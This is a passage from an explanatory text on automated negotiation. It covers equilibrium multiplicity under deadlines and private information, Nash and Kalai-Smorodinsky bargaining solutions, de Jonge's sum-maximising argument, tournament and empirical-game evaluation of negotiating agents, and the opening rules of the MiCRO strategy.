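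If both players are always selfish after a rejection, they agree on Rubinstein's division, which gives player 1 a share of 0.526 when it proposes first and d = 0.9. In another equilibrium, player 1 cooperates whenever player 2 has rejected an offer, and player 2 compensates player 1 for the loss of 0.2 in its next proposal. This makes rejecting more attractive to player 2, so player 1 has to offer more and keeps only 0.316. If player 2 doesn't compensate player 1, they return to Rubinstein's division, which is worse for player 2.

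This works because player 2 gains more from the cooperation than it gives up to compensate player 1. In Busch and Wen's second example, cooperation lowers player 1's payoff by 1.1 and raises player 2's by only 0.9, so compensation is not worthwhile and Rubinstein's division is the only equilibrium outcome. The defender has two replies for the negotiations considered here. First, an agent whose only payoff from disagreement is a fixed reservation value has no such side game to play. Second, a known last round would remove the extra equilibria from the prisoner's dilemma example, because no proposal that could compensate anyone follows the last rejection.

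In *Negotiations with Limited Specifiability*, Fukuda and Kamada (2020) dropped the requirement that a proposal settle everything. Each player announces a set of acceptable deals, and the negotiation ends when everyone has agreed and their sets have exactly one deal in common. The game has no deadline. Any eligible deal can be a subgame perfect outcome, because if a player departs from the plan, the others can insist on the eligible deal that is worst for that player. The outcome is unique only if every player prefers one individually rational deal to all the others.

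Partial proposals can also allow dominated deals as equilibrium outcomes. Suppose that three deals give the players 10 and 3, 7 and 10, and 4 and 5. The third is worse for both players than the second. It can sometimes still be an equilibrium outcome if both players would have to change their announcements together to reach the second deal, but not if player 1 can reach it by changing only its own announcement. The alternating offers protocol requires complete offers, so this problem arises only for negotiators who settle a contract piece by piece.

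### When the deadline is a time on the clock

Subgame perfect equilibria are hard to find for programs that negotiate under a deadline. These programs often do not know each other's utilities and may be unable to observe how long messages take to arrive. Future delays are also random and can take any value in a continuous range.

An agent that does not know the other's utilities cannot work out which refusals are credible. If the agents cannot observe delays, they may disagree about how much time is left or whether an offer has arrived. Subgame perfection tests strategies from points where both agents know what has happened so far, and there may then be very few such points. If future delays are random, backward induction has no definite last round to start from and would have to cover every possible arrival time.

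Economists have made the most progress with random delays. In Ma and Manove's model, where the delays are uniformly distributed, all symmetric Markov-perfect equilibria lead to the same expected division. In these equilibria, the players' behaviour depends on the current situation, such as the time left, and not on who made which offer earlier. This restriction rules out the kind of punishment that brought back E, so the result does not show that every subgame perfect equilibrium leads to the same division.

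The restriction has some independent support. In *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) let players make offers at random times before a fixed deadline, and the other players reply immediately. They found unique expected payoffs in Markov-perfect equilibrium but other payoffs in some subgame perfect equilibria. They could approximate only the Markov-perfect equilibria with games in which time moves in small steps. In their model, some players can make a deal without the rest. An earlier version, *A Continuous Model of Multilateral Bargaining with Random Arrival Times*, reports a unique subgame perfect equilibrium when everyone has to agree, as two negotiators must.

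*A non-cooperative foundation for the continuous Raiffa solution* (Driesen, Eccles and Wegner, 2017) also proved that payoffs are unique in a game closer to alternating offers. In that game, the player who rejects a proposal makes the next one, but only after a random wait. If the deadline comes first, both players get nothing.

Suppose that the average wait is one minute and the players are dividing a pie of size 1. With six seconds left, a player who refuses will probably not get another turn, so it accepts 0.09 and the proposer keeps 0.91. With one minute left it can insist on 0.43, and with three minutes left it can insist on 0.499. The last proposer's advantage disappears because nobody knows who will propose last.

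The theorem by Driesen and colleagues requires payoffs that vary continuously, but the same backward reasoning also works in the six-offer domain. Agent 2 gains 1 from B and 6 from D, so close to the deadline it accepts B unless its chance of another turn in time is better than one in six. The chance is that high when more than 11 seconds remain, and agent 1 then has to propose C. Agent 1 makes a similar calculation about D.

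| Time left | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 11 seconds | B | D |
| 11 to 17 seconds | C | D |
| Over 17 seconds | C | C |

For most of the negotiation, both agents propose and accept C. This is the defender's best reply to the complaint about the last proposer, and it works even for a short list. It also shows how much the agreement depends on timing, since with the same agents and offers, credible refusals lead to B with 101 rounds, D with 100 rounds and C with these random waits.

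These models still assume that the agents know how much time is left. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) considers players who lose track of it, such as an organisation whose members do not tell each other what they have proposed. Backward induction with a known deadline predicts immediate agreement, but players who do not know how much time is left may delay until the deadline. Two programs with accurate clocks should not have this problem, although they may not know when a message will arrive.

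### What an unexpected offer reveals

When the agents do not know each other's utilities, an offer is evidence about the agent that makes it. The agent that receives it can usually update its beliefs by considering which types of opponent would make that offer in equilibrium. If no type would, the equilibrium does not determine what the receiver should believe, and different assumptions about those beliefs can support different deals.

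The sale of the machine shows how this happens. The seller's minimum is still €300, but the buyer may value the machine at €500 or €400, and the seller puts the chance of €500 at one in four. The buyer proposes a price, and the seller either accepts it or names a final price in the second round, when all gains are worth 0.8 of their first-round value.

If the seller has learned nothing from the first offer, its best final price is €399, which either kind of buyer will accept. The seller's gain of €99 is worth €79.20 a round earlier, so it will accept an opening offer of €380. But suppose that both kinds of buyer plan to open with €390, and that the seller would take any other price as a sign of the high-value buyer. If the buyer offers €380, the seller refuses and asks for €499, so neither kind of buyer gains from that offer, and the machine sells for €390. The same argument works for every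 whole-euro price from €380 to €399, even though the last round is known and each refusal is optimal given what the seller believes.

A defender can question those beliefs. If the seller refuses €380, the high-value buyer loses almost all of a €110 gain, whereas the low-value buyer loses only €10. Both would save the same €10 if the seller accepted. The low-value buyer is therefore more likely to risk offering €380, and a seller who reasons this way will accept it. That leaves €380 as the only possible price of the original 20. The argument is sensible, but it adds a rule about beliefs to the requirement that refusals be credible.

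In other cases the trouble is that no pure equilibrium exists. Suppose that the chance of a high-value buyer is three in four.

1. If the two kinds of buyer open with different prices, the seller knows which one it faces and will accept no less than €460 from the high-value buyer. That buyer would do better by copying the low-value buyer's offer.

2. If they open with the same price, the seller does best by refusing anything below €420 and asking for €499. The low-value buyer cannot pay €420, and the high-value buyer would rather open with €460, which the seller always accepts.

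Neither arrangement is stable, so any equilibrium must involve randomisation. The computer scientists Bo An, Nicola Gatti and Victor Lesser likewise found that pure equilibria may not exist when negotiators have private information. The defender can allow random strategies, which guarantees that a finite game like this one has an equilibrium, but not that it has only one.

Some economists have tried to narrow the possibilities by using private information. They add a small chance that a negotiator is obstinate and will never give up a certain demand. Rational negotiators then imitate the obstinate ones to get a better deal. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), they do this while uncertain when the deadline will come. If obstinate negotiators stick to fixed demands, the outcomes approach the Nash bargaining solution as the chance of obstinacy becomes very small, however patient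 the rational negotiators are. If obstinate negotiators can follow more complicated plans, the outcomes approach those of the alternating-offers game without obstinate negotiators. Ozyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, lets one side set a deadline in another model with obstinate negotiators and obtains a unique, efficient deal.

These results show that private information does not always increase the number of equilibria. But a very small chance that a negotiator is obstinate can lead to different deals depending on how obstinate negotiators behave, and someone who has never met one has little evidence about that.

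## The view that a further principle must choose the equilibrium

Equilibrium selection is the task of picking one equilibrium from many. Some game theorists argue that rational players need a further principle for this, since all the candidates meet the definition of equilibrium. Nash's principle is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains over the reservation values. De Jonge prefers the largest sum of utilities, at least for an agent that plays both roles equally often. In the six-offer domain, C has the largest product and B has the largest sum.

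### Nash's demand game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, studied a game in which two players name their demands at the same time. If the pie covers both demands, the players get what they demanded. If not, both get their reservation values.

Suppose the pie is €100 and the reservation values are zero. Demands of €60 and €40 form an equilibrium, because either player would get nothing by asking for more and would get less by asking for less. The same is true of every other division that uses up the pie. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) points out that there are also mixed equilibria. In one of them, each player asks for €70 with probability 4/7 and €30 otherwise. They fail to agree about a third of the time, and each earns only €30 on average.

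To get a single answer, Nash made the players slightly unsure which demands were compatible. Suppose the size of the pie follows a bell curve with a mean of €100 and a standard deviation of €1. When the demands add up to €97.56, asking for another 10 cents raises the risk of failure by about 0.2 percentage points. The added risk costs a player asking for €70 an average of 14 cents, so it should ask for less. It costs a player asking for the other €27.56 less than 6 cents, so that player should ask for more. In the only equilibrium, both ask for €48.78 and fail to agree 0.7 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 10 cents, each asks for €49.84.

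The general argument uses the probability h(x₁, x₂) that demands of x₁ and x₂ are compatible. Player 1's expected gain is x₁h and player 2's is x₂h. The pair of demands that maximises x₁x₂h is an equilibrium, because each player's demand maximises that player's expected gain when the other's demand is fixed. As the uncertainty shrinks, h approaches 1 for feasible pairs and 0 for infeasible ones, so this equilibrium approaches the feasible pair with the largest product x₁x₂.

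Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics but did not see why it was relevant to the original game. Their doubt has some force, because the result depends on the kind of uncertainty. Suppose instead that the pie is equally likely to have any size from €99 to €101. The players can then be sure of €99, and every division of €99 that gives each of them at least €2 is an equilibrium. Demanding 10 cents more adds five percentage points to the risk of failure, which is too much for a player who already gets €2 or more. Nash's method works because it uses a bell curve, under which no total is certain to be available.

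In Rasmusen's model, each player chooses how tough to be. Being tougher wins a player a larger share of the pie but makes a breakdown more likely, and a player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown. In the simplest version, the players' shares are proportional to their toughness, and the chance of breakdown is their total toughness divided by 12. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses a toughness of 3, which gives them equal shares if they agree, but negotiations break down half the time. Rasmusen shows that other breakdown functions give the same equal split with an arbitrarily small risk of breakdown.

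### Four axioms and an objection

An earlier version of the paper, which Nash (1950) wrote for the RAND Corporation, describes two ways to derive a solution. One is to model the negotiation as a game. The other is to list general properties that any solution should have and show that only one solution has them all. Nash's 1950 article on bargaining used four such properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the solution is Pareto-optimal.
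- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the players gain equally.
- Invariance: the units in which either player's utility is measured make no difference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen deal does not, the choice stays the same.

The product follows from these in a few steps, provided the players can agree to lotteries between deals.

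1. Take the deal with the largest product of gains and choose units in which it is worth a gain of 1 to each player. Invariance allows this.

2. No deal can now have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and otherwise chose the original deal would have a product above 1.

3. Consider a larger problem that contains every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. It is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution is (1, 1).

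4. Remove the pairs that the original problem did not contain. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the solution is still (1, 1).

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last axiom. Suppose the available gains are (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) and all lotteries between them. Maximizing the product gives (75, 75). Now replace the middle deal with (100, 70). For every amount that player 1 might get, player 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But maximizing the product now gives (100, 70), so player 2 gets 5 less even though its possibilities have improved.

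Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with one that rules out such losses. Their solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain in any individually rational deal. In the example, each player could gain at most 100, both before and after the change. The change moves their solution from (75, 75) to about (77, 77), so player 2 benefits.

A defender of Nash could reply that player 1 benefits even more from the new deal, and that a player has no right to a larger share just because its options improved. Both axioms are plausible, but they contradict each other when combined with the other three, so a theorist who wants a unique answer has to give up one of them.

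### What goes wrong with a short list

Both solutions assume that the set of possible utilities is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two possible points is also possible. If the list of offers is finite, the set is convex only when lotteries over the offers are allowed. Without lotteries, several parts of the theory no longer hold.

The proof of Nash's result fails at its second step in the six-offer domain, where the gains over the reservation values are (10, 1) for B, (5, 4) for C and (2, 6) for D. In units that make C worth (1, 1), B is worth (2, 0.25), for a total of 2.25 compared with C's 2. Mixing a little of B into C by lottery would therefore give a larger product than C, but the agents have no such lottery. C still has the largest product on the list, but the four axioms no longer single it out.

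If lotteries were possible, C would not maximise the product of gains. The best lottery gives B with a probability of 62 per cent and F with a probability of 38 per cent. Its average gains are 5.8 and 3.7, with a product of 21.3, compared with 20 for C. Agent 1 would have to accept F whenever it was drawn, although F is worse for agent 1 than no deal.

The offer with the highest product of gains may also not be unique. Suppose a domain has two offers, worth (40, 60) and (60, 40), and both reservation values are 0. Both offers have a product of 2,400, and neither gives the agents the equal gains that symmetry requires. This tie could not occur in a convex set, because a coin toss between the offers would give each agent an expected 50, for a product of 2,500.

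The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has a related problem, since a short list rarely contains an offer that gives both agents the same fraction of their largest gain. A natural fix is to choose the offer that maximizes the smaller of the two fractions. In the six-offer domain, the largest gains are 10 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2. C gives them 50 and 67 per cent of these gains, while B gives agent 2 only 17 per cent and D gives agent 1 only 20 per cent, so this rule selects C.

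Nash's smoothing device also fails to select one equilibrium. When two players divide money, a tiny uncertainty matters because they can adjust their demands by a cent. Here, if agent 2 plans to accept B, its only alternative is to ask for C, and it loses its whole gain if agent 1 refuses. A small extra risk of failure does not change agent 2's choice, so the equilibria that end in B, C and D all remain.

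An early computer science paper, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, notes that Nash assumed a convex and continuous set of deals, which its own domains lack. It prefers negotiation rules that lead to the largest product of utilities, partly because this guarantees Pareto-optimal and individually rational deals. Economists had also studied finite domains, although De Jonge presents them as a case that other theorists had left aside. *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (Kıbrıs and Sertel, 2007) belongs to a line of work that includes solutions based only on how each side ranks the offers.

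### Other arguments for the product

The product has support that does not depend on Nash's axioms. In 1930, long before Nash, the economist Frederik Zeuthen argued that when two negotiators' proposals differ, the one who can tolerate less risk of a breakdown should give way. Suppose agent 1 proposes B and agent 2 proposes D. Agent 1 would gain 10 from B and 2 from D, so insisting on B is worthwhile as long as the risk of breakdown is below (10 − 2)/10, or 80 per cent. Agent 2 would gain 6 from D and 1 from B, so its limit is (6 − 1)/6, or 83 per cent. Agent 1 therefore gives way and proposes C. Agent 1's limit is then 60 per cent and agent 2's is 33 per cent, so agent 2 gives way and they agree on C.

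John Harsanyi showed that this procedure leads to Nash's solution. If agent 1's proposal gives gains of (x₁, x₂) and agent 2's gives (y₁, y₂), agent 1 has the lower limit when

(x₁ − y₁)/x₁ < (y₂ − x₂)/y₂,

which simplifies to x₁x₂ < y₁y₂. The agent whose proposal has the smaller product always gives way. Unlike Nash's smoothing, the comparison works for any two offers, however far apart they are.

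Harsanyi and Selten reached the product again in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, through an idea they called risk dominance. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure which of the two the other player has in mind. When each player has two choices, the test is to work out how much each would lose by being the only one to deviate from an equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

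Suppose each agent must name B or C, and they get a deal only if they name the same one. An agent that fails to match the other loses its whole gain, which is 10 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 at B, and 5 and 4 at C. The product of these losses is 10 at B and 20 at C, so C is risk-dominant. In this kind of game, the risk-dominant offer is always the one with the larger Nash product. Agent 2 should name B only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that agent 1 will do so, because it gains only 1 from B but 4 from C. Agent 1 will name C unless it thinks agent 2 is at least one-third likely to name B.

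H. Peyton Young's 1993 paper *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* models bargainers who rely on precedent rather than careful reasoning. Members of two groups, such as landlords and tenants, meet in random pairs and play the demand game. Each looks at a sample of the other side's past demands and chooses the best reply to it, though occasionally someone makes a mistake or experiments. Over time the population settles into a convention, such as 70 per cent for landlords, and stays there until enough mistakes accumulate to upset it.

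Some conventions are easier to upset than others. Suppose people make demands in steps of 5 per cent, and the convention is 70 for landlords and 30 for tenants. If a few tenants ask for 35 instead, a landlord who still asks for 70 will sometimes get nothing. The landlord does better to ask for 65 once more than 5/70, or 7 per cent, of the tenants in the sample have asked for 35. A tenant does better to drop to 25 only once more than 5/30, or 17 per cent, of the landlords in the sample have asked for 75. The side with the larger share gives way more easily, so conventions drift towards the middle. At 50–50, the threshold is 10 per cent for both sides.

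Young proved that, when mistakes are rare and the steps are small, the population spends nearly all its time close to the Nash bargaining solution. This result requires the two sides to look at equally large samples of past cases. If landlords look at more cases than tenants do, the convention favours landlords. The model also requires a population with a common history. Two companies that negotiate a contract once, using programs that nobody has encountered before, have no convention to follow.

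The outcome of Rubinstein's game also approaches Nash's solution as the players become more patient. In *On non-cooperative foundation and implementation of the Nash solution*, Duman and Trockel (2016) altered the game so that it gives Nash's solution exactly, not just in the limit. But they concluded that the game counts as implementing the solution only in very rare cases, where the players' possible preferences are extremely restricted.

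### The case for the sum

De Jonge starts with finite domains and first reduces a negotiation to a concession game, in which each agent makes just one choice, the least favorable eligible offer it is willing to concede to. If the two choices are incompatible, there is no deal. If both agents choose the same offer, they agree on it. If both concede further than they need to, either chosen offer could be the outcome, and the game gives each agent the average of its payoffs from the two.

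For the six-offer domain, the concession game looks like this. Each cell gives agent 1's utility and then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 concedes to B | Agent 2 concedes to C | Agent 2 concedes to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 concedes to B** | 12, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 concedes to C** | 9.5, 4.5 | 7, 6 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 concedes to D** | 8, 5.5 | 5.5, 7 | 4, 8 |

The three cells on the diagonal are the pure equilibria. The concession game leaves out the order and timing of offers, but the two agents may still aim at different deals.

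The next step is to assume that people use a negotiating program equally often in role 1 and role 2. We can call this assumption role equifrequency. A tournament can arrange this by having every pair of programs play each domain twice, swapping roles the second time. A trading firm that buys about as often as it sells might come close.

Under this assumption, a designer chooses an algorithm that contains a strategy for each role, and cares about its average utility over both roles. Two such designers are playing a symmetric game, because they have the same algorithms to choose from and the same payoffs. If both are rational and have the same information, the argument goes, they will reason in the same way and choose the same algorithm.

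An algorithm that contains strategy s₁ for role 1 and s₂ for role 2 then meets a copy of itself. Its average utility is

½ × [u₁(s₁, s₂) + u₂(s₁, s₂)],

or half the sum of the two agents' utilities in the original game. Neither designer gains by changing algorithms exactly when s₁ and s₂ are best responses to each other, because any change to the algorithm is a change to what it does in one role or the other. So the algorithm must contain an equilibrium of the original game, and both designers do best if it is the equilibrium with the largest sum.

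This gives the max-sum procedure:

1. List the eligible offers and write out the concession game.
2. Find its equilibria, including those that involve randomisation.
3. Add up the two agents' expected utilities in each equilibrium.
4. Choose the equilibrium with the largest sum.

In the six-offer domain, the sums are 15 for B, 13 for C and 12 for D. No cell in the table has a sum above 15, so no mixed equilibrium can do better, and the procedure picks B. An agent that always agrees on B gets 12 in role 1 and 3 in role 2, for an average of 7.5, compared with 6.5 for C.

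In role 2, the agent accepts 3 when it could have had 6 from C because it expects to be in role 1 just as often and to get 12 there, not out of generosity. It also doesn't need to trust its opponent to reciprocate, since accepting 3 is already the best response to an opponent that will not go below 12.

### When the largest sum is a tie

In the two-offer domain with utilities (40, 60) and (60, 40), the last step does not give a single answer. Each agent can either insist on 60 or accept 40.

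| | Agent 2 insists on 60 | Agent 2 accepts 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists on 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Agent 1 accepts 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

There are two pure equilibria, in each of which one agent insists and the other accepts. There is also a mixed one. Let p be the probability that an agent insists on 60. Its opponent gets 60(1 − p) by insisting and 40p + 50(1 − p) by accepting. These are equal when

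60 − 60p = 50 − 10p,

so p = 0.2. Each agent then earns 48 on average, and both insist at once 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time, which leaves them without a deal.

The utilities sum to 100 in each pure equilibrium and 96 in the mixed one. Choosing the largest sum therefore leaves two equilibria, and the utilities give no reason to prefer either, since swapping the roles turns one into the other. Two designers who each picked one at random would match half the time. When they match, each algorithm earns 50. When they don't, both agents insist in one arrangement of the roles and both accept in the other, so each algorithm earns an average of 25. The overall average is 37.5, compared with 48 in the mixed equilibrium.

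A selection procedure that uses only the utilities, and gives the same answer whichever role comes first, therefore cannot choose either pure equilibrium. It chooses the mixed one, in which each agent insists on 60 one time in five and otherwise accepts 40. Designers who could agree in advance that the agent making the first proposal gets its favourite outcome would average 50 per negotiation in the long run, 2 points more than in the mixed equilibrium, but they cannot derive that convention from the utilities.

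When agents bargain over money, several outcomes often tie for the largest sum of gains. In the sale of the machine, every price from €301 to €499 gives the same sum. Requiring equal treatment of the roles breaks this tie, because €400 is the only price that stays the same when the buyer's and seller's gains are swapped. A firm that is the buyer as often as the seller gains €100 on average at any of these prices, as long as both sides choose the same one.

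Bill and Jack's barter produces a tie that symmetry cannot break. The next table shows what the rules select in each of these domains.

| Domain | Largest product of gains | Kalai-Smorodinsky, adapted to a list | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six offers | C | C | B |
| Barter | 24 for Bill, 11 for Jack | 24 for Bill, 11 for Jack | 28 and 8, or 26 and 10 |
| Sale of the machine | €400 | €400 | any price from €301 to €499 |
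| Two offers | tie | tie | tie |

In the barter, maximising the product of the two gains leads to the deal Nash gave as the solution in 1950, in which Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Compared with that deal, maximising the sum would leave Jack 1 or 3 utility points worse off and Bill 2 or 4 better off. But the case for maximising the sum does not apply here, because Bill and Jack do not swap places.

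### Agents and roles

The usual objection to the sum is that it depends on the units of utility, which are arbitrary. In the six-offer domain, tripling all of role 2's utilities moves the highest sum from B to D, while C still has the highest product.

De Jonge replies that this confuses agents with roles. Under role equifrequency, each agent has one utility scale for both roles, so changing its units multiplies the agent's utilities in role 1 and role 2 by the same number. Suppose Ann, one of two agents, triples all her utilities. The table gives her average utility for each offer if she plays both roles equally often, and compares this with the result of tripling only the utilities of role 2.

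| Offer | Original average | Ann triples her whole scale | Only role 2's utilities triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.5 | 22.5 | 10.5 |
| C | 6.5 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| D | 6 | 18 | 14 |

If Ann triples all her utilities, B remains her best offer and nothing changes for her opponent. Tripling only role 2's utilities makes outcomes in role 2 matter three times as much, relative to those in role 1, to anyone who plays both, so it is more than a change of units. Before the tripling, Ann lost 8 in role 1 and gained 5 in role 2 by moving from B to D. Afterwards she gains 15 in role 2, so she has a good reason to prefer D.

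The reply is sound for an agent that has one scale for both roles, such as a tournament program that collects points or a firm that counts its profits in euros. It is weaker for a program that a software company sells to many customers, half of them buyers and half sellers, because each customer has only one role even though the program plays both equally often. A seller who gives up €8 is not compensated by another customer's gain, and adding the customers' utilities together brings back the problem of comparing utility between people.

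The roles don't have to be exactly balanced for both agents to prefer B. An agent that plays role 1 in a fraction w of its negotiations gets an average of 3 + 9w from always agreeing on B, 6 + w from C and 8 − 4w from D. B is best when w is above 5/13, or about 38 per cent, and D is best when w is lower. If two agents meet each other repeatedly and neither has role 1 more than 61 per cent of the time, both prefer B. Outside that range they disagree, and the game between their designers is no longer symmetric. C, the compromise that the product selects, is not best for any w, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average and can rely on its opponents to cooperate has no reason to choose it.

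### A game between the principles

That last condition matters because an opponent might maximise the product. De Jonge considers a game in which designers choose between the two principles, with the following average payoffs to the row player.

| | Opponent maximises the sum | Opponent maximises the product |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximise the sum** | 6 | 2 |
| **Maximise the product** | 3.5 | 5 |

A domain with two offers, worth (10, 2) and (4, 6), and reservation values of 0 gives these numbers. The first offer has the larger sum, 12 against 10, and the second has the larger product, 24 against 20, so two sum-maximisers always agree on the first offer and average 6, while two product-maximisers always agree on the second and average 5.

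When the two kinds meet, the result depends on their roles. If the sum-maximiser has role 1, it insists on 10 while its opponent insists on 6, and they get nothing. If the roles are reversed, the product-maximiser will accept 4 and the sum-maximiser will accept 2, so they could reach either deal. The average of the two deals is 7 for the product-maximiser and 4 for the sum-maximiser. Over both arrangements, the product-maximiser averages 3.5 and the sum-maximiser 2.

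It is an equilibrium for both designers to maximise the sum, and also for both to maximise the product. A designer who expects the opponent to maximise the sum gets 6 by doing the same and 3.5 by maximising the product. One who expects the opponent to maximise the product gets 5 by doing the same and 2 by maximising the sum. Both designers get more when both maximise the sum, which favours de Jonge's principle if each can be certain that the other will follow it.

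However, the product pair is risk-dominant. A designer who deviates alone from the product pair loses 3, while one who deviates alone from the sum pair loses 2.5. Maximising the sum is therefore better only if the opponent does so with probability above 3/5.5, or about 55 per cent. A designer who has no idea what to expect, and so gives each principle an even chance, would average 4 with the sum and 4.25 with the product.

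The two principles have become two equilibria, so choosing between them takes another principle. In their 1988 theory, Harsanyi and Selten would choose the sum pair, because they gave priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone and used risk dominance only when no such equilibrium existed. Harsanyi later put risk dominance first, which would favour the product. Evolutionary models like Young's also favour the product here, because in a symmetric game with two choices, rare mistakes upset the risk-dominant convention less easily than the other one.

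De Jonge's symmetry argument gives a reason to choose the sum. If two designers are bound to reason alike, they can ignore the cells in which they choose differently, and 6 is better than 5. But the argument works only if each designer is confident that the other accepts it, and a designer who has read Nash but not de Jonge would be just as rational.

The size of the risk varies by domain. In the six-offer domain, two sum-maximisers average 7.5 and two product-maximisers 6.5. When a sum-maximiser meets a product-maximiser, they average 3.25 and 5.75 respectively. Maximising the sum is therefore the better choice only if more than 65 per cent of opponents also do so. If the offers are instead worth (20, 2) and (5, 9), with reservation values of 0, product-maximisers still prefer the second offer. But two sum-maximisers again average more than two product-maximisers, and maximising the sum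 is now also risk-dominant, because the share needed falls to 47 per cent.

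## The view that agents should be measured against each other

Whether a designer should maximise the sum or the product depends on how many of the opposing programs in use make the same choice. Some researchers therefore set theoretical equilibria aside, collect existing agents and have them negotiate with each other.

This approach has practical advantages. Even the six-offer domain allows an enormous number of strategies, and the domains in ANAC's 2022 league had roughly 200 to 10,000 offers. Nobody can search every strategy for such a domain, but a computer can easily run a few dozen programs against each other in every combination. Researchers also don't have to assume that the agents are rational or know each other's utilities, because the results reflect any agents that are poorly informed or badly written.

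### Tournament scores

A tournament score is an agent's average utility over all its negotiations with the other entrants. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes how the 2022 league calculated it. Each of the 19 agents met every other agent 50 times, in a new random domain each time. Each pair had 60 seconds to agree, and both agents got 0 if they failed. The organisers then repeated the tournament with the utility functions swapped, in case one side of a domain was better than the other. They ran the whole procedure five times, totalling 85,500 negotiations. *ChargingBoul* (2025) reports that the agent of that name came second on individual utility, only 0.001 behind the winner.

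More negotiations reduce the effect of luck, but they don't change which opponents an agent meets. Suppose three kinds of program negotiate over the six-offer domain and play both roles equally often. Hard never settles for less than 12 in role 1 or 8 in role 2. Fixed always proposes C and accepts nothing worse. Naive accepts the first proposal it receives, and opens with A when it goes first. The table gives the average utility of the program on the left against each opponent.

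| | Against Hard | Against Fixed | Against Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Fixed | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Naive | 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

If one Hard, two Fixed and one Naive program enter a tournament, Hard wins with an average of 5.33. The Fixed programs score 5 each and Naive scores 4.67. Hard reaches a deal only with Naive, but that deal is good enough to put it first. Without Naive, Hard drops to 2 and comes last, while the Fixed programs get 4.25 each. A weak entrant therefore gives the biggest advantage to whichever program exploits it most, so the ranking depends partly on which programs enter.

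The tournament also doesn't match programs against copies of themselves. Two Hard programs never agree, so each gets 2. This matters if people are likely to copy the winner, as they may well do after a public competition.

Researchers know about this problem. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) describes a program that won an ANAC-style tournament with an average score of 0.795, against 0.756 for the runner-up. Because the program's presence changed the other agents' scores, the researchers ran the tournament again without it. Renting goes further in the propositions that accompany *Learning in Automated Negotiation*, arguing that ranking agents by average utility "limits progress in automated negotiation research".

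### Treating the choice of agent as a game

Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses the same measurements but treats the choice of a program as a single move in a game, with the measured average utilities as the payoffs. An empirical Nash equilibrium is a combination of programs in which no designer could score higher by switching to another tested program.

De Jonge, whose textbook gained a chapter on evaluation in January 2026, illustrates the difference with four fictional agents. MegaBarter3000 would win a tournament because it has the best average score, 0.615, while IlPadrino averages only 0.508. But the empirical game favours IlPadrino because it is the only one of the four that is a best response to itself. If every designer chose IlPadrino, none would gain by switching to another agent, but any of them would if they had all chosen MegaBarter3000.

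The average is the more useful measure for a designer who enters a program once, against a field like the one already measured, but equilibrium matters more if the designer expects competitors to study the results and choose again.

The method has the same problem as the theory it was meant to avoid, because an empirical game can also have several equilibria. In the table above, two Fixed programs form an equilibrium because no program gets more than 6.5 against Fixed, and two Hard programs form another because no program gets more than 2 against Hard. The game between sum-maximisers and product-maximisers had two equilibria for similar reasons.

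The result also depends on which programs are in the set. Suppose a fourth program, Soft, makes high demands at first but will eventually accept 4 in role 1 and 3 in role 2. It averages 3.5 against Hard, so a designer facing Hard would choose Soft, and the pair of Hard programs is no longer an equilibrium. Instead, it is an equilibrium for one designer to choose Hard and get 10 while the other chooses Soft and gets 3.5. The Fixed pair is still an equilibrium, but a fifth program might change that too. An empirical equilibrium shows only that nobody gains by switching to another program the researcher has tested.

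Measurement error is also a problem, because an average that is off by 0.01 barely changes a tournament score but can change which program is the best response, and so add or remove an equilibrium. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly when more than two agents negotiate. If copies are allowed, four programs can fill three seats in 20 ways, and 19 programs can fill them in 1,330.

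### Eliminating the weakest agent first

De Jonge proposes a middle way called sequential elimination ranking. The researcher calculates every agent's average, removes the agent with the lowest, and recalculates the averages using only negotiations among those that remain. This continues until one agent is left. Agents are ranked by the order of elimination, with the first one removed ranked last.

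In the tournament with one Hard, two Fixed and one Naive, Naive is eliminated first. Without Naive, Hard's average falls to 2, and it is eliminated next. The two Fixed programs share first place. The method needs no new negotiations and always produces a ranking, apart from ties, however many equilibria the empirical game has.

Eliminating the lowest-scoring agents in turn is a sensible fix for tournaments with a few very weak entrants, but the result still depends on which agents enter. An agent that does badly because many opponents are exploitable can be eliminated before those opponents are. If there were three Naive programs instead of one, Hard would average 8, each Fixed program 5.6 and each Naive program 5.8. The Fixed programs would be eliminated first, and Hard would win.

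### How MiCRO concedes

De Jonge's entry in this kind of comparison is MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), a very simple strategy that does not model its opponent and has no settings to tune. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* gives the exact rules.

1. Before the negotiation, the agent sorts all the offers from best to worst by its own utility.
2. On each turn, it compares *m*, the number of different offers it has proposed, with *n*, the number of different offers it has received.
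3. If *m* is no greater than *n*, the agent is ready to concede. It accepts the latest proposal if that is at least as good as the next offer on its list. Otherwise it proposes that next offer.
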